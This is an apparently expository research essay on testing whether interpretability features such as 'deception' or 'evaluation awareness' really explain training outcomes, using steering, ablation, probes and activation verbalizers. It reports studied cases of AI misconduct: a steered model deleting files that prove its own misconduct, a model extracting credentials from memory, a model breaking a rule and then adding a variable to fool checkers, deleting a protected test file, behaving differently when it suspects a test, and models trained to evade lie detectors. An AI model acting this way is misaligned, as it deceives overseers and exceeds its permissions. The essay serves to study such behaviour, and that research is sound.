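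4. Use prompts that are in neither version's training data, and report the result for every run. A thousand responses from one model give a precise estimate for that model, but they don't show how much another run would differ.
5. Train a further version with a known amount of deceptive data, to check that the feature rises when it should.
6. Count actual deceptive answers as well, with judges who don't know which version wrote them.

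If the feature is lower in all four runs with the honesty data than in all four without it, the probability of getting that result by chance is at most 1 in 70. The earlier figure of 2 in 70 allowed for a difference in either direction. A developer who can't do eight full runs could repeat only the stage that uses the honesty data, starting each time from the same checkpoint. The conclusion would then apply only to that stage and that checkpoint.

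## Testing the label with interventions and independent measures

If a "deception" feature is weaker in all four runs with the honesty data, the data probably weakened it, but the feature may still have little to do with whether the model deceives anyone. Researchers can test this by changing the feature and watching what the model does, or by measuring deception with a method that doesn't use the feature.

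### What steering and ablation change

Steering adds a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the model's activations, multiplied by a chosen amount $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. Ablation removes only what the feature was contributing, which is its strength $f(\mathbf{x})$ times its direction:

$$\text{steering: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d} \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

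Suppose a feature fires at strength 4 on 3 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt. Ablation changes the activations at only those 3 tokens. Steering with $\alpha = -8$ at every token changes the activations at all 1,000, each by more than ablation would. Such activations may never have occurred during training, so the model's response to them is uncertain evidence of what the feature normally does.

The result can depend on the steering strength. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) describes a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that made the model's fiction more sensory at a strength of 4.5, but at 7.5 the story turned into academic prose. An "envy" feature looked like a partial failure at strength 12, with 5 or 6 favourable judgments out of 10, and a success at 16, with 8. A study that reports only one strength may therefore have missed the best one.

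Even a clear effect doesn't settle what a feature means. If suppressing a feature makes a model lie more, the feature might represent honesty, the risk of getting caught, or the part of the prompt that forbids lying. Steering can show that a feature influences a behaviour, but to choose between several labels, researchers need a situation in which the labels predict different effects.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

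Four of the features that became more active during Sonnet 4.5's post-training had labels that suggested evaluation awareness. Anthropic suppressed each of these in turn, as well as six other SAE features and four contrast vectors. The six had labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". A contrast vector is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. Researchers don't have to label a contrast vector, because they choose the contrast in advance, but the two prompts may also differ in ways they didn't intend.

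The table shows results from three sets of tests. "Mentions a test" is the share of responses in which the normal model wrote that the situation looked like a test.

| Test | Mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
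| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing each of the 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about testing. For most directions, the model took misaligned actions in either none or 1% to 5% of cases. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

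The random-feature control matters more than the individual percentages. If a direction had no effect, a prompt whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change for better or worse, so three changes for the worse and none for the better would occur one time in 8. Eight for the worse and none for the better would occur one time in 256, but with 14 directions tested, the chance that at least one would produce a result this strong is up to about 5%. Random features produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 runs, which is much harder to explain as luck.

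Still, the control rules out only one explanation, that any strong enough intervention makes the model misbehave. A random feature probably has nothing to do with emails, audits or incriminating files. A more informative control would suppress features that are active on the honeypots for other reasons, such as the one for colons in JSON, as well as features for caution or wrongdoing. The random features also matched the other SAE features in size, but not the contrast vectors, which the researchers scaled differently.

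In one scenario, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed a contrast vector for testing versus conversation, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when models misbehave without steering. The researchers acknowledged that steering might simply have damaged its reasoning.

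Anthropic also raised a rival explanation for the whole experiment, which is that the directions might mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one suppresses the other. Anthropic thought this less likely because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, and the texts that activate the features don't seem to concern ethics. This reply is reasonable for the contrast vectors but partly circular for the SAE features, because it relies on an interpretation of the features that the experiment was supposed to test.

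The "fake or suspicious content" feature, for example, may respond to fraud within the story instead of to a test, and suppressing either kind of alertness could lead to misconduct. To separate these explanations, researchers could suppress the feature on realistic tasks that the model doesn't take for tests:

| What the feature represents | Misconduct on obvious tests | Misconduct on realistic tasks | Unrelated work |
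|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of a test | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Alertness to fraud | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Something needed for careful reasoning | May rise | May rise | Gets worse |

Anthropic also ran a broader experiment, in which another model played the user over several turns in 50 scenarios. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. In one case, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so suppression had evidently not simply erased its knowledge of the rules. But these scenarios were artificial too, so the results can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

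Outside commentators raised a similar concern when Anthropic repeated the steering on Claude Opus 4.5. Suppression reduced remarks about testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. One commentator wanted Anthropic to steer until the remarks disappeared. Another replied that this might also suppress other things, such as the model's willingness to say something controversial or its awareness of what influences its decisions. A model that no longer mentions tests may also still recognise them. A third suggestion was to build contrast vectors from closely matched pairs by turning real user requests into very similar tests.

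For Mythos Preview, Anthropic improved the control for the contrast vectors by building control vectors from ordinary sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing vectors for evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception were small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

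### From a steering effect to a training effect

If a feature rises during training and also restrains misconduct when researchers manipulate it, its rise may help explain why the model's conduct improved. Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion about the "fake or suspicious content" feature, calling its rise "likely partially responsible" for the improvement on honeypots. The inference depends on the size of the rise and its effect, as well as their direction. Suppose misconduct falls by 0.2 percentage points for each unit of a feature's strength, and the feature rises by half a unit during training. The rise then explains a fall of 0.1 points, even if researchers can change misconduct by 8 points by pushing the feature 40 units.

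One check is whether ordinary variation in the feature predicts ordinary variation in behaviour. The researchers sampled ten responses from the earlier checkpoint to each of the 100 honeypots, because the final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, they checked whether the four features could distinguish good responses from bad ones. The features did slightly better than chance, and by an even smaller margin when measured on the prompts alone. The researchers concluded that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation.

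Suppression raised the earlier checkpoint's rate of misaligned actions more than the final model's, in some cases above the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. If the rest of training had only increased evaluation awareness, suppressing it should have made the two checkpoints behave about equally badly. The final model still behaved better, so the researchers concluded that it had also improved in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. This is a fairly good argument, but it assumes that steering suppressed the awareness equally well in both checkpoints.

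### A feature that helps and hinders the same action

Steering a feature can have the reverse of the effect its label suggests. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code should presumably lead to more unsafe code, but Anthropic found a case in Mythos Preview in which it did the opposite.

The model had to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but lacked the login credentials to sign it. It searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired several times, most strongly when the model proposed the tools for extracting them from memory. The researchers then replayed the situation with the feature at different strengths.

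| Change to the feature | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | Pursued the task by ordinary means and searched less for credentials |
| Unchanged | Searched for credentials |
| Moderately strengthened | Often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused |

Both changes reduced the search, in different ways. In other situations, a moderate push increased the misaligned action and a stronger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A small amount of the feature would then make the model consider the action, while a large amount would make it refuse. This is supported by the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature, which were all negative and intense, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". The similarities were low, at 0.13 or less, though random directions in a model this large would be closer to zero.

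If this feature's activation rose between two checkpoints, researchers could not tell from the label alone whether the later model was more reckless or more careful. They would have to steer both checkpoints at several strengths, on the type of task in question, to find out which side of the turning point each was on.

Emotion vectors also had surprising effects. The researchers derived these directions from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. Steering an early version of the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Someone who judged the vectors by their names might have expected the calm ones to make the model safer.

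Here the researchers also checked the activations without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before harmless choices in similar transcripts, and negative ones were less active. This agrees with the steering results, and the two together are more convincing than either alone. Between the base model and the final model, the emotion vectors changed little, but persona vectors for rigour became more active. This fits the idea that post-training taught the model to deliberate before it acts. It is better evidence than a ranked label because the researchers had also tested how those vectors affect behaviour.

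### A random feature that passed as "confusion"

Steering tests can also fail in the way they score the output. Presa and de Oliveira wanted to find features that make a model express particular emotions, and screened their candidates in three stages:

1. Find the 25 words that the feature's direction makes most likely as output.
2. Have a language model rate from 1 to 10 how well those words fit the emotion.
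3. Steer the model with the feature, and have five other language models each choose one of twelve emotions for the resulting text.

A text counted only if at least three of the five judges chose the same emotion for it. To confirm a feature, one emotion had to meet that threshold in at least four of seven texts, and no other emotion could meet it in more than one. Several features of Llama 3.1 8B illustrate why the researchers wanted all three stages.

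| Feature | Words it promotes | Rating of the words | Emotion in the steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25003 | "comedy", "comedian" | 10 | Embarrassment in 2 of 3 texts |
| 64849 | "beauty" | 10 | Awe, instead of appreciation of beauty |
| 115327 | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | 7 | Awe in 3 of 3 texts |
| 120000, chosen at random | – | – | Confusion in 6 of 7 texts |

The output words of the first two features match their labels almost perfectly, but steering with them produces something else. Steering with the third reliably produces the labeled emotion, even though its output words don't suggest it. Steering with the random feature made the text incoherent, and the judges, who had to choose one of the twelve emotions, chose confusion for six of the seven texts, which met the standard for a confirmed "confusion" feature.

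Using five judges did not prevent this error, because they all made the same reasonable choice from a bad set of options. An option for "incoherent" or "none of these" would have helped. Presa and de Oliveira now include two random features in every test. Two are enough to reveal such a problem but too few to estimate how often random features pass.

The same thing could happen in a safety test. If steering impairs a model's ability to follow instructions, the model might delete a file or reveal a secret, and a grader who looks only for misconduct would count this as misalignment. Anthropic removed garbled responses from the Sonnet 4.5 results for this reason. But a model can become less careful well before its writing turns to nonsense, so it also helps to measure how well the steered model performs on ordinary tasks.

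### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The most convincing use of features to explain a training outcome so far started with a clear change in behaviour. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, for example by writing fantasies about ruling the world. This is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training and found that a few features for toxic or sarcastic personas had become more active. They could increase or reduce the misalignment by steering the model with these features.

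This case has several elements that the system-card comparisons lack. The researchers knew from the model's answers that training had made it worse, so they didn't need the labels to show this. They compared models trained on many different narrow tasks, so the features are less likely to merely reflect the topic of one dataset. They then used steering to test whether the features contributed to the behaviour.

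Other researchers partly replicated the result on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they trained on bad medical advice. They recorded each model's average activation just before it began to answer and subtracted the same average from before training. They then searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the 200 whose directions were most similar to this difference. They selected ten of these per model by hand, using automatic labels, a language model's ratings of each feature's relevance to misalignment, and the effects of steering on 32 multiple-choice questions.

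One of the Llama features fired on jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil persona, and steering with it produced plans for mass destruction. Ablating the ten features, all in a single layer, substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions and left the answers coherent. Some misalignment remained, so the ten features account for only part of it. In a quick check with three training runs per model, the sets of features looked fairly stable from run to run.

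The evidence for the labels is weaker than the evidence for the causal result. The ten Llama features included one for opposites and one for nonsense, which made the model explain how to get rich by folding a paper clip 17 times. The ten Qwen features included one for sarcasm. These features may well increase the number of answers that a grader marks as misaligned, but "misaligned persona" is a loose name for what they have in common. The multiple-choice test could also reward an irrelevant feature. For instance, a feature that made the model prefer the letter A would change the model's score on questions where A was the misaligned answer.

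Many of the same features also grew stronger when the researchers trained the models on good medical advice, though usually by less. Some of the increase after training on bad advice may therefore have come from fine-tuning on medical text of any kind. Comparing the models trained on bad advice with those trained on good advice, rather than with the original models, gives a better estimate of what the bad advice did.

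### Lie detectors with and without features

A probe is a simple independent measure that doesn't require steering. A developer who wants to know whether training made a model less deceptive can train one on examples of lies and truthful answers, and compare it with the labelled features.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. According to the prompt in one example, an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The deceptive answer, addressed to an executive, is that nothing unusual has happened. They trained two detectors on about 3,000 of these examples, one using the model's raw activations and the other using 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained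 words related to deception.

They compared the detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC | Lie–truth pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| SAE features with deception labels | 0.903 | 9.7% |

The features contain information about lying, but the plain probe made about one-fourteenth as many ranking errors. It also did better with only 300 training examples, where one might expect preselected features to help.

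The comparison doesn't show whether the dictionary or the labels were to blame. The search words included "juggle", "twist", "proof" and "evidence", so some of the selected features probably had little to do with lying. The search may also have missed features that respond to lies because their labels contained none of those words. A third detector that could use every feature in the dictionary would help separate the two explanations.

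Like a feature, the plain probe needs to be checked on new data, near misses and both checkpoints. Cundy and Gleave tested it on the same kind of data that they had used to train it, and found that it relied partly on how answers were phrased. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught about 90% of lies. If one answer in 100 were a lie, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. The probe's advantage is that its training examples show what counts as "deception", so other people can inspect and criticise the definition.

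A measure can also lose its independence if developers train against it. Cundy and Gleave simulated a process in which people tend to prefer lies unless a detector flags them. After reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the model lied in 93% of its answers on a sample of 100 questions, compared with 8% when the detector caught 95%. Training could therefore make a model more honest or teach it to tell lies that the detector misses, and the detector's readings might fall in both cases. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, although it sometimes fixed problems that its monitoring had revealed. Developers who base a claim on a feature or probe should report whether and how they used it in training, including to find problems to fix.

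### When behaviour changes and the representation does not

Many claims about training assume that a model behaves more safely because it has become better at recognising danger. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. For each module, they measured how well a probe could tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how much the module pushed the model towards refusing.

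To measure the second, they took an intermediate activation $\mathbf{h}$ and calculated the score $z$ that each word would get if the model chose its next word at that point. With $R$ for a set of refusal words and $C$ for a set of compliance words, the evidence for refusal is

$$E(\mathbf{h}) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(\mathbf{h})} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(\mathbf{h})}$$

A module's contribution is the change in $E$ when its output is added. If a module raises $E$ by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones, its harm-selective contribution is the difference, 2. A module that raises $E$ equally on both has a harm-selective contribution of zero, since it would only make the model refuse both kinds of request more often.

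Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and their accuracy did not systematically improve with post-training. However, the harm-selective contribution of the MLPs increased in all 18 pairs. Weng and colleagues also compared the refusal words with 16 matched sets of other words. The MLPs favoured refusal words about as much as the others in the base models (a ratio of 1.10), but much more after post-training (4.20). A general increase in the MLPs' effect on all words therefore cannot alone explain the change. A "harmful request" feature that is equally strong before and after safety training is therefore not evidence that the training failed.

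The comparison has some limits. A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, and a probe that is already close to perfect accuracy can't show much improvement. The main results used the chat template for the post-trained models but not for the base models. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same input, the increase in refusal remained, although its location within the model varied.

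Sycophancy is a clearer example because the behaviour changed so much. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training. The older model agreed with a user's false belief 39% of the time, and the newer one did so 3.5% of the time. Pandey also ranked attention heads, the small units that make up an attention module, by how strongly they responded to false statements in two settings, when a user asserted one and when the model assessed one on its own.

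| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 for both settings | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in sycophancy after removing the "sycophancy" direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The overlap barely changed. This doesn't prove that both models used the same heads, because each count compares two settings within one model. But the last row shows that the signal was still present in Llama 3.3 and still affected behaviour.

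The label in that row can also mislead, because removing the "sycophancy" direction makes the model more sycophantic. Pandey derived the direction by comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, so it seems to carry the information that the user is wrong, which the model needs in order to disagree. In the small Gemma 2 2B, switching off the heads shared by the two settings raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. A report that "sycophancy representations persisted through training" could therefore sound alarming, even though a model without them might be more sycophantic.

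Pandey backed up the comparison with a controlled experiment. Preference training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Control models received the same amount of training on neutral examples. To see whether the internal signal had changed, Pandey trained a probe on sycophancy prompts and measured how well it detected false statements elsewhere. Its AUC changed by less than 0.026, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set beforehand. Setting such a margin is good practice for any claim that a feature stayed the same, because a study may find no significant change simply because it was too small.

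The different combinations of feature and behaviour call for different conclusions:

| Feature | Behaviour | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" falls | Lying falls | The label may be right, but something else could have lowered both |
| "Deception" falls | Lying stays the same | The label is wrong, the model now represents deception differently, or it has learned to evade a detector |
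| "Harmful request" stays the same | Harmful answers fall | Training changed how the model uses what it recognises |
| "Unsafe code" rises | Unsafe actions fall | The feature may help to trigger refusal |

In all four cases, measurements of behaviour are the main evidence of whether the model has improved, and the feature helps to explain how.

### What labels are good for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are useful mainly when researchers don't yet know what to look for. They point to two large studies in which simpler methods did at least as well when the concept was already known. In one, SAE features added nothing to plain probes across 113 classification tasks. In the other, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting a concept, and prompting and fine-tuning beat it at making a model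 express one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after such results.

Peng, Movva and colleagues describe successes of a different kind. In one, researchers asked which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, and an SAE supplied candidates such as protest or economic inequality. A probe can't produce such a list because someone has to choose its concept first. For a training claim, this suggests using a ranked list of labels to decide what to investigate, then building a separate test for each interesting candidate. If "fake or suspicious content" tops the list, the next step is to measure how often the model recognises tests and how it behaves when it doesn't.

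Anthropic gives labelled features a larger role. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, it recommended that examining model internals become a standard part of safety testing before release, since a model may recognise behavioural tests. The audit produced an estimate of how the model might behave if it were less aware of being tested, which transcripts could not provide. That estimate came from features, contrast vectors and random controls together, so the case for internal audits doesn't depend on treating any one label as a measurement.

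The two positions agree on most points but differ over what to do when no behavioural test is available, as with a model that might hide its intentions. A labelled feature may be among the best evidence in that situation, but it is also hardest to validate then, because nobody has confirmed examples of the behaviour to test it on.

### Descriptions in free text

A newer approach replaces fixed labels with a language model's free-text description of each activation. Natural Language Autoencoders (2026) uses this approach, as does the activation oracle that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to do this and renamed the tool an activation verbalizer.

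The verbalizer's descriptions can be far more specific than a feature label. In one training task, the model was required to avoid macros but used them anyway, then added an unused variable to claim that it had not. The verbalizer described the variable as a compliance marker aimed at potential checkers. A label such as "deception" would not have identified whom the model was trying to fool.

A fluent description also needs validation. Anthropic warns that verbalizer output may include false details, and treats a concept as well supported only when it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens. Repetition makes random error less likely, but not systematic error. If the verbalizer tends to describe any dramatic scene as a safety test, it will do so at every token of that scene. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the repeated descriptions share a method, so their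 agreement is weak convergent evidence.

Comparisons with other methods gave mixed results. In simulated audits, the verbalizer and the model's own words together indicated evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work at Anthropic, the verbalizer indicated it in only seven, or 0.3%. The low rate in real work is useful discriminant evidence, although coding sessions contain fewer dramatic situations than audits. Anthropic also noted that false readings might be more common in high-stakes real use. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

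In another episode, the model deleted a test file that it had instructions not to modify. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader fired. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer, and suggested that the SAE's dictionary might be too small to contain the right feature. That may be correct, but the verbalizer could also have mentioned grading because the prompt said that most of the reward came from making failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the supposed awareness affected what the model did.

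Researchers could test such a readout much as they would test a label. They could match a real coding session with a simulated one for content and drama, and count how often the verbalizer mentions a test in each. They could remove the sentence about reward from the prompt and see whether the descriptions of a grader disappear. To compare two checkpoints, they would also need to check that a verbalizer trained on one describes the other equally well, because otherwise a change in the descriptions might reflect the verbalizer's errors.
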